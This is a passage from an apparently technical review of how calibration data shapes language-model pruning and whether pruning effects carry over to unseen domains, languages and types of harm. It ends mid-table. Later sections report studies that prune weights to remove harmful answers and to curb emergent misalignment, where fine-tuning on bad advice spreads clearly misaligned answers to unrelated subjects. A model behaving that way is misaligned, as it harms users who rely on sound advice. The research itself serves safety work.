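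The contrast between harmful answers and factual knowledge may depend on which factual questions were tested. Orgad and colleagues varied the capability and the model, but their factual experiment used a single sample of questions from many subjects. Questions from one field might share more weights that other abilities don't need, so factual knowledge could be easier to separate if researchers removed it one field at a time.

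## How the choice of calibration data changes what survives

Most training-free importance scores depend on how active a neuron is on the calibration text. A neuron can therefore score low because the model doesn't need it or because nothing in the text activates it. For example, a neuron that responds only to computer code will score close to zero on newspaper articles, even if the model can't program without it.

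An invented example shows how little text can change the outcome. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.1 on every token of prose and 5 on every token of code. A second neuron has an activation of 1 on both, and their outgoing weights are the same size. On pure prose, the first neuron scores a tenth as much as the second, so pruning would delete it first. If 5 percent of the tokens are code, its root mean square activation, the measure that Wanda uses, becomes

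$$\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.1^2 + 0.05 \times 5^2} \approx 1.12$$

and it now outranks the second neuron. Its mean absolute activation, the measure that Pochinkov and Schoots prefer, is still only about 0.35, so a ranking by that measure would delete it first even now. Whether a few pages of code protect the skill depends on the score as well as the sample.

Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *GPrune-LLM*, ranked the neurons in each feed-forward layer using different text samples and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.98 between samples from the same source, but 0.62 between Wikipedia articles and *Wall Street Journal* articles. Some neurons moved much further in the rankings than others. More text from the same source would therefore correct only a small random error, because the larger error comes from the choice of source.

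### How much text the scores need

Small samples can be enough for a narrow task. Yang and colleagues got nearly the same results with ten labelled examples as with the full SST-2 set of film reviews. They could also do without labels by computing the score for every possible answer to a review and adding the results. Dong and colleagues needed only 25 problems per domain to choose experts. In *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from enlarging a small sample when they kept 24 of the 32 experts in each layer of GPT-OSS-20B.

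Harmful answers needed more calibration data than film reviews, perhaps because harmful requests cover many more subjects. For harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues got better results with 412 examples than with 128.

The length of each calibration sample can also matter. Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.9 to 8.5 when the calibration passages were 2,048 tokens long, and to 29.2 when they were 128 tokens long. By contrast, Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, found that passage length had little effect on average accuracy. The results may differ because perplexity is a more sensitive measure than accuracy.

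The effect of the calibration data's format is hard to separate from the effect of its quantity. Bandari and colleagues tried two formats for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one, each sample contained a single question without its answer, padded with filler tokens. In the other, questions and answers filled the whole sample. Average accuracy on nine tests was 20 percent with the first format and 38 percent with the second. They attribute the difference to the worked examples, but the first format also contained far less real text. When they varied the number of question-and-answer pairs, most of the improvement on GSM8K came between five pairs and ten.

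Adding step-by-step reasoning to the answers in the calibration data raised accuracy on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, from 28.7 to 30.7 percent, but lowered it from 35.7 to 31.1 percent on a test of whether one text follows from another. Orgad and colleagues found that plain text worked better than chat-formatted text for removing harmful answers.

### Web text as the default

For years, most researchers calibrated on C4, a large cleaned collection of English web pages. It is convenient but has gaps. For example, its creators discarded every page that contained a curly bracket, because such pages were often code.

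Bandari and colleagues compared C4 with three other pretraining datasets as calibration data. With Wanda, the pruned models averaged between 36.2 and 38.2 percent on the nine tests, down from 45.4 percent before pruning. The Pile gave the highest average, 1.6 points above C4. With SparseGPT, the averages for the four datasets were within a point of each other. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the deleted ones, so it isn't strictly training-free.

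They also calibrated on each test's own training data, but this often didn't give the best score on that test. In the main comparison on Llama 2-Chat, a test's own data gave the highest score on only one of the nine tests, a set of common-sense questions. For e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, calibrating on pronoun puzzles worked best.

This result is weaker than it looks because the unpruned model solved only 6 percent of the GSM8K problems and did little better than guessing on the pronoun puzzles, so there was little ability for pruning to preserve on those tests. Many of the differences were also less than a point. The broad type of data did matter in some cases. Accuracy on SVAMP was 27 to 29 percent after calibration on any of the three arithmetic sets, but 21 percent after calibration on e-SNLI.

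The calibration text also needs to be meaningful. Average accuracy was 38 percent with text from the Pile, 28 percent with random letters and digits, and 22 percent with only dots.

### Tasks that depend most on the sample

Ding and colleagues ran a wider comparison, with nine calibration sets and 24 tests. Scores varied the most on sentiment classification. The table gives some of their results for Wanda. Yelp involves classifying customer reviews as positive or negative, so guessing scores 50 percent. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions.

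| Model and test | Calibrated on C4 | Calibrated on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Yelp | 95.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, Yelp | 89.9 | 50.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, ARC-Easy | 70.1 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B, ARC-Easy | 66.6 | 35.7 |

Although SST-2 is a sentiment dataset, calibrating on it reduced these models to guessing on another sentiment test. Averaged across methods and pruning rates, SST-2 was also the worst of the nine calibration sets for performance on SST-2 itself.

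This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who preserved the same task using ten of its examples. The likely explanation is that their score depends on the right answer, so it reflects the task even when the text is short and repetitive, while Wanda's depends only on the weights and the activations the text produces. SST-2 consists of short phrases from film reviews, which probably exercise too little of the model for Wanda to identify everything the model needs to read a longer review.

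The claims about which tasks are robust need some caution. Ding and colleagues describe question answering as sensitive to the calibration data in one passage and stable in another, citing ARC-Easy both times. The table supports the first description. They also count semantic similarity and logical reasoning as robust, but several of those tests had scores close to guessing whatever the calibration data, so their stability is weak evidence of robustness. SciQ, a science test, is better evidence because its accuracy stayed between 90 and 91 percent for all nine sets.

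A two-choice test can also exaggerate the effect. A model that gives the same answer to every review scores 50 percent, even if it could still tell good reviews from bad ones when prompted differently. The older LLaMA-7B scored 50 percent on Yelp after only a tenth of its weights were pruned, which suggests that the prompt was a problem before pruning did much damage.

### Combining general and specialist text

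A hospital or law firm that prunes a model wants to keep both its specialist knowledge and its ordinary reading skills. Williams, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2025), in *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains*, calibrated on an equal mixture of general and domain text. Their method, MixCal, builds on SparseGPT, which uses a matrix $H$ to decide which weights to delete and how to adjust the others:

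$$H = 2X^{\top}X$$

Here $X$ contains the activations entering a layer, with one row per token. $H$ records which activations are large and which tend to rise and fall together. Simply pooling the two kinds of text gives a weighted sum of their separate matrices. MixCal instead adds the activations from a domain passage, $X_d$, to those from a general passage, $X_g$:

$$Z = \sqrt{\alpha}\,X_d + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,X_g$$

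$$2Z^{\top}Z = 2\alpha X_d^{\top}X_d + 2(1-\alpha)X_g^{\top}X_g + 2\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\bigl(X_d^{\top}X_g + X_g^{\top}X_d\bigr)$$

The first two terms are the same as for pooled text, and the last is new. Williams and colleagues interpret it as measuring how well the two sets of activations align. Since the method pairs unrelated passages, this term should mostly reflect each channel's average activation in the two kinds of text, and so favour channels that are active in both. Williams and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 throughout.

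The table shows how much of its original accuracy Llama 3.1 8B kept after losing half its weights. D-Pruner, an earlier domain-specific method, computes gradients on domain text.

| Method | Legal | Biomedical | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT with general text | 72.9% | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| D-Pruner | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| MixCal | 88.6% | 86.5% | 92.6% |

Protecting the domain therefore did not reduce general ability. The gain was even larger in Yi 1.5 6B, a Chinese model, where legal accuracy rose from 47 to 90 percent of the original.

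Much of this benefit comes from pooling the two kinds of text, not from MixCal's extra term. When Williams and colleagues pooled them, average perplexity across five models fell from 7.2 to 6.7 on legal text, and MixCal did not lower it further. On biomedical text, pooling lowered perplexity from 16.4 to 15.1, and MixCal lowered it to 14.4. The domain samples came from the training portions of benchmarks that also supplied most of the test questions, so some of the accuracy gain may come from matching the questions' style.

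### Calibrating in another language

Comparing languages is cleaner because a researcher can collect the same type of web text in each language. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) used calibration text in seven languages to prune half the weights of multilingual models, including Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B.

Calibrating in the target language gave the lowest perplexity. With Wanda, Llama's perplexity on Arabic text was 30.1 after calibration in Arabic and 44.5 after calibration in English. But this didn't reliably lead to better answers. The target language was the best choice in 58 percent of the comparisons for Llama and 46 percent for Aya, though the confidence intervals overlapped in many cases. Both figures are far above the 14 percent expected from choosing one of the seven languages at random, so the target language is a sensible first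 choice.

Some of the results are hard to explain. On an English reading test, Llama pruned with SparseGPT answered 60.5 percent of the questions correctly after calibration in English and 69.1 percent after calibration in Russian. Calibration on a mix of the two languages, with the same total amount of text, gave 61.8 percent. The mix did worse than Russian alone in all six test languages.

Calibrating on all seven languages beat calibrating on the best single language in five of the six versions of the reading test, though mostly by about a point. Kurz and colleagues found no rule for predicting which combinations would work.

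No calibration language protected the model's memory for facts. On questions that Llama had to answer without a source text, its English score fell from 38.6 to between 18 and 22, whichever language was used for calibration. Kurz and colleagues suggest that calibration preserves the dominant features of a language but misses subtler features that knowledge and reasoning require in any language. Merullo and colleagues found that rare facts rely on directions that few texts use, so a general sample of any language would probably miss many of them.

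### When a second source makes things worse

Adding a second source of calibration data should reduce any bias in scores computed from one source. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting half of LLaMA2-7B. They started with FANG, which groups neurons by the kind of text they process, and calibrated it on Wikipedia. They then added the newspaper articles in three simple ways and compared the results with their own method, GPrune-LLM. Accuracy is the average over seven common-sense tests.

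| How the scores use the text | Perplexity, Wikipedia | Perplexity, newspaper | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 36.3 | 154.2 | 45.7 |
| Both, averaging the scores | 43.0 | 115.9 | 42.2 |
| Both, averaging the ranks | 50.3 | 144.7 | 42.8 |
| Both, pooling the text | 42.9 | 114.2 | 42.0 |
| Both, with GPrune-LLM | 36.8 | 129.8 | 47.2 |

Adding the newspaper text lowered the model's perplexity on newspaper text, but it worsened the model's predictions of Wikipedia text and reduced its accuracy on the common-sense tests.

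A change in the model's default answer could account for part of the drop in accuracy. BoolQ, one of the seven tests, asks yes-or-no questions, and always answering yes scores about 62 percent. FANG scored 61.6 percent on it. A related method, FLAP, scored 39.6 percent after a cut of the same size, close to the score for always answering no. Switching from always answering yes to always answering no would lower the seven-test average by about three points, even if the model lost no common sense.

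Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation. When all the neurons in a layer are ranked together, those that respond strongly to one dataset can displace others that are moderately useful across datasets. GPrune-LLM therefore groups neurons whose ranks change in similar ways between datasets and compares them only within their group. For groups with unreliable rankings, it uses scores from whichever dataset gives more repeatable results. It then learns how much to delete from each group.

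That last step, learning how much to delete, is a form of training, although it leaves the surviving weights unchanged. It accounts for much of the improvement over FLAP, raising accuracy from 41.5 to 44.9 percent. Grouping the neurons by behaviour added only 0.3 points, and choosing the more reliable dataset added another 1.2. The simple mixtures had no learned step, so the gap between them and GPrune-LLM overstates the benefit of handling the two datasets carefully.

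Mixing calibration text from different domains made little difference in another test of structured pruning. In *Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined encyclopaedia articles, web pages, code and mathematics, and reported that the mixture consistently beat text from a single domain. After a 25 percent cut, however, Qwen2.5-14B's average score on six tests was 53.94 with the mixture and 53.96 without it. After a 50 percent cut, the averages were 37.4 and 35.9, but guessing would average about 33.

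### Pruned models that beat the original

Salim and colleagues compared three calibration sets for pruning the experts of GPT-OSS-20B: C4, competition mathematics problems, and a private collection of Traditional Chinese text from 26 subjects. They then tested the model on mathematics problems (MathQA) and general knowledge (MMLU).

| Calibration data | MathQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 36.5 | 56.3 |
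| Competition mathematics | 40.8 | 58.5 |
| C4 | 38.9 | 61.7 |
| Private Chinese text | 40.5 | 61.1 |

Mathematics data gave the best mathematics score, and C4 web text gave the best general knowledge score. The differences were small enough that web text is a reasonable default here. For seven languages, English text worked about as well as text in the matching language under moderate pruning, but less well under heavy pruning.

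Oddly, all three pruned models beat the original. Salim and colleagues suggest that training spreads tokens evenly across the experts, which makes some experts redundant, so removing them could help the rest. Redundancy would explain why pruning does little harm, but it is a less convincing explanation for a five-point gain on general knowledge.

The unpruned score is suspiciously low. In OpenAI's tests, this model scored above 80 percent on MMLU when it reasoned before answering. The test settings probably drew out only part of the model's knowledge, and pruning may have changed its answering style more than its knowledge, as it did for Qwen1.5 on medical research questions. The results are therefore better evidence about the differences between calibration sets than about whether pruning improves a model, though those differences could also partly reflect changes in answering style.

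### Averages that hide the loss of a skill

Most of these studies judge a calibration set by the pruned model's average score on common-sense tests. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, argue that this average hides most of the effect of calibration data. They grouped nine tests into four abilities (general language and knowledge, common sense, code, and mathematics) and measured each as a share of the original model's score. They compared 15 single-source calibration sets with mixed sets, each containing 128 passages.

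The table gives some of their results with 60 percent of the weights removed. MetaMath is a set of mathematics problems with worked solutions. The balanced mixture contains equal amounts of text for each of the four abilities, and the code-heavy mixture contains extra code.

| Calibration data | Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT: general | Code | Maths | Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda: general | Code | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
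| C4 | 60.7 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 63.9 | 8.7 | 28.2 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 54.8 | 34.5 | 52.9 |
| Code-heavy mixture | 58.1 | 59.8 | 21.8 | 62.7 | 47.4 | 37.9 |
| Balanced mixture | 59.7 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 63.4 | 46.1 | 47.7 |

Llama kept almost none of its coding ability after calibration on C4. With the balanced mixture, it kept about half, with almost no loss of general ability. Yet average accuracy on two common-sense tests differed by less than three points across the four strategies that Xu and colleagues compared, so the choice of calibration data would seem hardly to matter if judged by those tests alone.

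Changing the calibration data can raise one ability and lower another with little effect on the average over all four. In Llama models pruned with Wanda, calibrating on each of four single sources gave overall scores within a point of each other, but scores for coding and general ability each varied by about seven points.

The size of the effect also depends on the pruning method. Llama's overall score varied by 19 points with SparseGPT and by only 4 with Wanda. This may be because SparseGPT uses the calibration data twice, to choose which weights to delete and to adjust the others. It may also be because Wanda damaged Llama so badly at this depth that there was less ability left to protect. Wanda left more of Qwen's ability intact, and there the balanced mixture beat C4 by 37 points on code. Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights, so the choice of data can determine whether a skill survives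 just by changing which weights are deleted.

The choice of calibration data matters more as more weights are removed. For Llama pruned with SparseGPT, the balanced mixture led C4 overall by 4.6 points with 30 percent of the weights removed, 17.2 with half removed and 18.8 with 60 percent removed. This may explain why He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found C4 competitive for preserving code under more moderate pruning.

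Xu and colleagues also looked for properties that make a source useful. Text that was harder for the original model to predict tended to preserve general ability, while easier text tended to preserve code and mathematics. But they ran 48 such tests, and after they corrected for that number, the only significant result was that repetitive text preserved general ability less well. These tests are much weaker evidence than the direct comparison of mixtures.

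A developer who lacks suitable calibration text for every skill can generate it with the model. Xu and colleagues prompted the unpruned model to produce examples of each ability, then selected passages of suitable difficulty with little repetition. Llama pruned with SparseGPT using this text scored 57.1 overall, close to the 58.8 it scored with the balanced mixture and well above the 44.3 and 46.7 from earlier methods that generate one general pool of text.

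These results resolve much of the disagreement about mixtures. Adding code and mathematics protected those abilities but made little difference to common sense. Wu and colleagues added the same kinds of text but tested only common sense, where even a good mixture would have made little difference. Liu and colleagues combined two kinds of edited English prose, neither of which resembled their tests. Williams and colleagues added text from the domains they tested and saw a large gain. A mixture seems to help when it covers an ability that the first source misses, not simply because it is more varied. This doesn't explain why adding English to Russian hurt, or why some mixtures did worse than a single source instead of about the same.

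### What this means for removing a skill

Nearly all this evidence is about preserving abilities rather than removing them. In a removal experiment, the retain set determines which abilities pruning protects, so any ability missing from it is at risk. Pruning calibrated on C4 severely damaged coding ability even though the method never targeted code, because the sample contained almost nothing that would protect it. A removal experiment whose retain set contains only English web text could harm programming or Arabic in the same way.

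However, a broader retain set can also protect the skill that the researcher wants to remove. The balanced mixture would be a poor retain set for removing coding ability, since a quarter of it is code. Taking out the code is easy, but it is harder to decide whether to take out related skills such as mathematics. Keeping mathematics in the retain set protects neurons that it shares with code, but taking it out may cause the model to lose its mathematical ability as well. The results for Llama suggest that the two skills rely on partly different weights, since the code-heavy mixture preserved 60 percent of coding ability but only 22 percent of mathematical ability.

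The forget set determines what counts as the skill. Examples of a task may not activate everything the task needs. Calibrating on SST-2, for example, failed to preserve sentiment classification. Pruning with a forget set of short programming exercises might therefore select neurons for the layout of such exercises and miss others that matter for larger programs. Scores that measure a neuron's effect on the right answer should be less vulnerable to this problem than scores based on activity alone, but no experiment here removes a skill with both kinds of score while varying the calibration data.

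It is also unclear whether these effects would be as large when pruning is used to remove a specific capability. The largest differences appeared after deleting half or more of a model's weights, which requires choosing among many weights with middling scores. Orgad and colleagues deleted far fewer, all from the top of the ranking for harmful answers. Rankings might be more stable there, which would make the choice of data less important, but each weight also matters more, so a mistake could do more damage. Their comparisons of sample size and format are the main direct evidence on calibration data for removal by pruning. A fuller test would vary the forget and retain sets one at a time and report each remaining ability separately.

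## Whether the effect carries over to unseen domains

Researchers choose what to prune using one sample of text, but they usually want the effect to hold more widely. If they isolate mathematical ability using problems from one year's competition, they want the pruned model to solve the next year's problems too. If they use a few hundred examples to remove a model's ability to write malware, they want it to fail on other malware requests as well. To check, they test the pruned model on an unseen domain, meaning one that wasn't used to choose what to prune, although the original model may well have trained on it.

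Testing on unseen domains shows whether an isolated task still works on new data, or whether a removed task stays lost. A good result for isolation can be a bad one for removal. Suppose a researcher prunes a model to keep coding and hopes to remove everything else. If mathematics survives because it uses many of the same neurons, the pruning looks good as compression, but it has not removed mathematics. So when a paper reports that a pruned specialist generalises well to related tasks, that result also shows that the model can still do those tasks.

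### A related task in T5

Yang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind in their study of T5. They pruned the model using scores from RTE and, separately, scores from SST-2, then tested both pruned models on QNLI. RTE and QNLI are both inference tasks, which involve judging how one text relates to another, while SST-2 involves classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

The model pruned for RTE kept its accuracy on QNLI better than the model pruned for SST-2. When only the decoder was pruned, using RTE data even preserved accuracy on QNLI better than using QNLI's own data. These results were published as curves, so the size of the differences is hard to state.

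The surprising result for the decoder may be due more to the scores than to the tasks. Scoring neurons without the correct labels, as Yang and colleagues did, also preserved QNLI in the decoder better than using the labelled data. QNLI's own labelled scores therefore seem to have been a poor guide to its decoder neurons, so other scores could easily do better.

RTE and QNLI are also related in a rather shallow way, because T5's standard format uses the same two labels for both, "entailment" and "not_entailment", whereas SST-2 uses "positive" and "negative". The importance score depends on the correct label, so pruning based on RTE would tend to keep neurons that help produce QNLI's labels. Testing a related task with different labels would show how much of the benefit comes from a shared skill.

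The SST-2 curve also shows how isolating sentiment affected an inference task. Most isolation experiments test only the task researchers want to keep, so the curve is a rare direct measure of what isolation removes. But it covers only one pair of tasks, and both require the model to pick a short label.

### The type of task and the dataset

Liang and colleagues ran a wider version of this test with SEAP. They used each of 14 datasets in turn as the only calibration data, pruned the model, and tested it on the other tasks. Accuracy generally fell less when the calibration and test datasets were of the same type, such as mathematics. In several cases, calibrating on a related dataset worked as well as calibrating on the test's own data, or better. They conclude that the type of task matters more than the particular dataset.

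This supports SEAP's use of one mask for each type of task. It is weaker evidence about capability removal, because each loss was measured against the result from the best calibration set rather than the unpruned model's. A large loss therefore means that another calibration set would have protected the task better, but it doesn't show how much of the model's ability at the task remained.

Dong and colleagues tested transfer within a single subject, mathematics. They used problems from the 2023 edition of AIME, an American competition, to choose which of DeepSeek-R1's experts to keep, then tested the pruned model on three later competitions. With half its experts deleted, the model did slightly better than the full model on all three, scoring 79.2 against 77.1 on AIME 2024, 68.3 against 66.7 on AIME 2025, and 45.3 against 44.4 on another contest held in February 2025. These gains are too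 small to mean much with so few problems, but the results show no sign that the pruning was fitted to the 2023 problems.

The chosen experts were also similar from one competition to another. When Dong and colleagues used each of four competitions to select the top 128 of the 256 experts in each layer, any two selections shared more than 84 percent of their experts. Two random selections of that size would share about 50 percent.

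However, the subject alone was not enough. They also selected experts using ordinary pretraining text from the same field instead of problems with the model's own worked answers:

| Text used to choose the experts | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems with the model's answers | 79.2 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| Pretraining text from the same field | 29.3 | 38.3 | 66.2 |
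| General web text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.9 |

The pruning transferred well from one competition to the next but badly from mathematical text to competition problems. DeepSeek-R1 solves problems by writing long chains of reasoning, and ordinary text about mathematics probably doesn't activate the experts it needs for that. Performance on science suffered much less, perhaps because the science test is multiple choice and depends more on knowledge that the pretraining text also contains. For pruning, a domain therefore includes the kind of writing as well as the subject.

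### Translation into new languages

The broadest test of a kept task is in translation. In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) kept the experts that the router used most during translation and deleted the others, removing more from the middle layers. They worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B.

All their calibration data came from FLoRes, a collection of the same passages in about 200 languages. They then tested the pruned models on different material: European Union law in German, encyclopaedia articles about Kyoto in Japanese, technical writing in Bengali, and song lyrics, novels and subtitles in Egyptian Arabic. As they deleted more experts, quality on these texts declined in broadly the same way as on FLoRes.

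The effect also carried over to new languages. One model, calibrated on translation from English into German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic, was also tested on Russian, Spanish and Mandarin. Results for the three unseen languages followed nearly the same curve as those for the other four. All three have plenty of training text, so the result may not hold for languages that have less.

One likely reason is that the languages use many of the same experts. Martin and colleagues pruned separately for each language, keeping a quarter of the experts each time. For any two languages, around 60 percent of the experts kept for at least one were kept for both. Random selections with the same number of experts in every layer would overlap by about 14 percent. The pruning kept more experts in some layers than others, which raises the overlap expected by chance, but the real overlap was still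 far higher.

A simple ratio helps to compare the loss on unseen data with the loss on familiar data:

$$T = \frac{1 - u'/u}{1 - c'/c}$$

Here $c$ and $c'$ are the scores in the calibration domain before and after pruning, and $u$ and $u'$ are those in the unseen domain. $T$ is 1 if pruning lowered both scores by the same proportion, and 0 if it left the unseen-domain score unchanged.

Martin and colleagues report results on FLoRes and on WMT24++, a separate translation benchmark. After they deleted 62.5 percent of the experts, the average quality score fell from 0.942 to 0.896 on FLoRes and from 0.830 to 0.771 on WMT24++. The relative losses are 4.9 and 7.1 percent, so

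$$T = \frac{(0.830 - 0.771)/0.830}{(0.942 - 0.896)/0.942} \approx 1.5$$

The same calculation for their other two cuts without retraining gives this:

| Experts deleted | Loss on FLoRes | Loss on WMT24++ | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7 |
| 62.5% | 4.9% | 7.1% | 1.5 |
| 69% | 8.8% | 11.6% | 1.3 |

The curves have a similar shape, but performance on the unseen benchmark fell about 1.5 times as much. The drops in the first row are too small for the ratio to be very reliable. For someone who wants a small translator, a 2 percent drop after deleting half the experts is still an excellent result.

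The direction of translation mattered more than whether it was used for calibration. Deleting 69 percent of the experts lowered scores by 12 percent for translation from English, which was used for calibration, but by only 6 percent for translation into English, which was not. Martin and colleagues suggest that writing in another language is harder than understanding it and more easily damaged. An unseen task can therefore lose less of its score than the calibration task just because it is easier.

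Martin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only translation, so none of this shows what other abilities the translators lost. They expected translation not to need the capacity that supports mathematics, tool use and factual knowledge, but a model that translates legal and technical text might well keep some ability in those areas. They also tried deleting the experts that translation used most, and translation collapsed sooner than under random deletion. This might be a way to remove translation, but they did not test what else it damaged.

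### When a related skill survives

Dong and colleagues did test other skills. They pruned DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, coding or science, keeping half of the experts each time, and ran each pruned model on six kinds of task. The bold scores are for the domain each model was meant to keep. In the computer tasks, the model operates a computer as an agent. The last row comes from their main comparison, where they kept 128 randomly chosen experts per layer.

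| Experts kept for | Competition mathematics | Coding | Science | Computer tasks | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (full model) | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 40.5 | 92.7 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics | **79.2** | 46.1 | 46.9 | 3.5 | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Coding | 38.0 | **61.1** | 39.9 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 53.0 |
| Science | 64.6 | 53.6 | **70.1** | 4.2 | 75.9 | 57.5 |
| Random choice | 8.3 | 21.0 | 35.0 | 7.6 | 57.7 | 0.0 |

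Dong and colleagues present these results as a sign that the pruned models generalise, especially to similar fields, and suggest that each one keeps a core of experts for reasoning. This is useful if the goal is a smaller model with some flexibility, but isolating science failed to remove coding. The science model kept 85 percent of the full model's coding score and 84 percent of its mathematics score.

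After isolation, each model's score on the domain it was meant to keep barely fell or even rose, so the ratio $T$ would divide by a number close to zero and is not useful here. The share of the original score that a model retains is a better measure.

Mathematics survived better in the science model than science did in the mathematics model, with scores of 64.6 and 46.9 respectively. This is plausibly because many science problems involve calculation and so use experts that mathematics needs, while competition mathematics uses few experts that are useful for biology.

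Some skills suffered badly. The mathematics model kept only 9 percent of the full model's score on computer tasks, and both the mathematics and coding models did worse on medical questions than the model with randomly chosen experts. This is some of the best evidence that isolating one skill can selectively damage another. I would not put much weight on the exact gap, because random deletion gives erratic results on these tests. The randomly pruned model scored 57.7 on medical questions but zero on finance, which suggests that it sometimes failed to give a usable answer.

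The choice of unseen test can therefore make the same model look narrow or broad. The mathematics model looks as if it has lost nearly everything outside its field when tested on computer tasks, but it keeps 73 percent of the original score on coding. Anyone who argues that a pruned specialist is safe because it has lost a dangerous skill should test that skill and the skills most closely related to it, since an average over distant tasks would make the model look safer than it is.

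### Removing one type of harm and testing another

Orgad and colleagues ran the most careful transfer test for removal. To find out whether harmful answers rely on one shared set of weights or on a separate set for each type of harm, they selected weights using one type and tested the pruned model on another. The types were malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content.

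The main difficulty is that the categories overlap. A request for malware that steals personal data, for instance, belongs to both malware and privacy violation. If such requests were in the sample, a cut based on malware would have seen some privacy violations too. For every pair of categories, Orgad and colleagues therefore did the following:

1. A language model labelled each example with all the categories that applied.
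2. They kept the examples that belonged to the first category but not the second, and checked by hand that none of the second remained.
3. They used only these examples to choose the weights to prune.
4. They tested the model on the second category, using a separate collection of requests from which they had removed any that also belonged to the first.

Refusals were disabled for this test so that a model could not score well just by declining. For almost every pair of harm types, pruning the weights found with one type substantially reduced harmful answers of the other. For example, pruning weights found with malware also reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm, and adult content. The top-ranked weights for different harms also overlapped substantially.

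The behavioural result is the stronger evidence, because the experiment on factual knowledge showed that overlap between lists poorly predicts what pruning will damage.

General damage could account for some of the transfer, because a model that writes worse text of every kind will also write less useful harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tested a pair only if at least 50 examples remained after filtering, because pruning with smaller samples often harmed the model's general abilities. This reduces the problem, but the samples were still much smaller than the 412 examples used for the main results.

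The effect may carry over between types of harm because they share a mechanism for producing harmful content, or only because developers trained the model to refuse all of them. The second explanation fits the finding that alignment training makes harmful answers easier to separate from other abilities. It would also mean that the transfer depends on what developers chose to have the model refuse, and that pruning for other harms might not reduce a type of harm missing from the alignment training. Developers commonly train models to refuse all five categories tested here, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

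### Removal in other languages

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether pruning worked in languages other than English, the language of their calibration data. They translated the harmful requests into nine other languages and compared the original and pruned models. Harmfulness fell in every language for all three models.

The ratio $T$ works well here with English as the calibration domain. The table compares English with the average for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the three languages with the least training text.

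| Model | English | Bengali, Swahili and Javanese | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.026 → 0.004 | 0.107 → 0.007 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.088 → 0.011 | 0.077 → 0.015 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.095 → 0.013 | 0.081 → 0.026 | 0.79 |

For removal, the goal is a ratio near 1. The reduction transferred almost completely in the two smaller models and somewhat less well in the largest. The smallest drop was 59 percent, for Bengali in the largest model, where the score fell from 0.032 to 0.013, compared with a drop of 86 percent in English. In a harder version of the test, in which the original models gave many more harmful answers, pruning reduced the average score by more than 99 percent in all three models.

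These numbers probably overstate the transfer. The original models already refused most of the requests, so the starting scores in the table are low and small changes have a large effect on the ratio. More importantly, the models could refuse in both versions of the language test, and pruning makes them refuse more often. The pruned models gave fewer harmful answers in other languages, but the results don't show whether they had become less able to write them.

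A comparison with refusals disabled gives a lower figure. Among the cuts of Llama that lowered factual accuracy by at most five points, the best reduced harmfulness by 82 percent on requests from the same collection as the calibration data. On the separate collection, harmfulness fell from 0.67 to 0.35, a reduction of 48 percent, so the ratio of the two reductions is about 0.6. This is a rough estimate because the two percentages may come from slightly different cuts, but it suggests that a new set of requests in the same language can weaken the effect more than the language test implies.

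### Transfer between kinds of bad advice

The experiments on emergent misalignment involve more steps of transfer. Orgad and colleagues used three sets of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance, with 6,000 examples each. They set aside 1,000 from each set for choosing which weights to prune and trained the model on the other 5,000. They could then prune the weights found with medical advice, train the pruned model on financial advice, and ask it open-ended questions about neither subject.

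A judge model scored the answers. An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if it was clearly misaligned, reasonably coherent, and unrelated to the training subject. The last condition matters because a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally give risky answers to a question about making money. Those answers don't show that the bad behaviour has spread beyond that subject.

Pruning the weights found with one subject usually also reduced the spread of bad behaviour after training on another. Pruning random weights did not, and pruning the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally and much less. The effect therefore transferred between subjects within emergent misalignment, but pruning for harmful answers did little to reduce emergent misalignment, even though both are forms of bad behaviour.

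That limit suggests that the transfer between types of harm does not come from a general set of weights for everything a developer would call misaligned. It also means that removing harmful answers doesn't necessarily protect the model against emergent misalignment.

### Effects on neighbouring abilities

Pruning that removes a capability on unseen examples may also affect other abilities. After pruning to remove harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues tested two closely related abilities that developers want to keep: recognising a harmful request and explaining why it is harmful. The table shows the results. For the last three rows, the researchers prevented the model from refusing.

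| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
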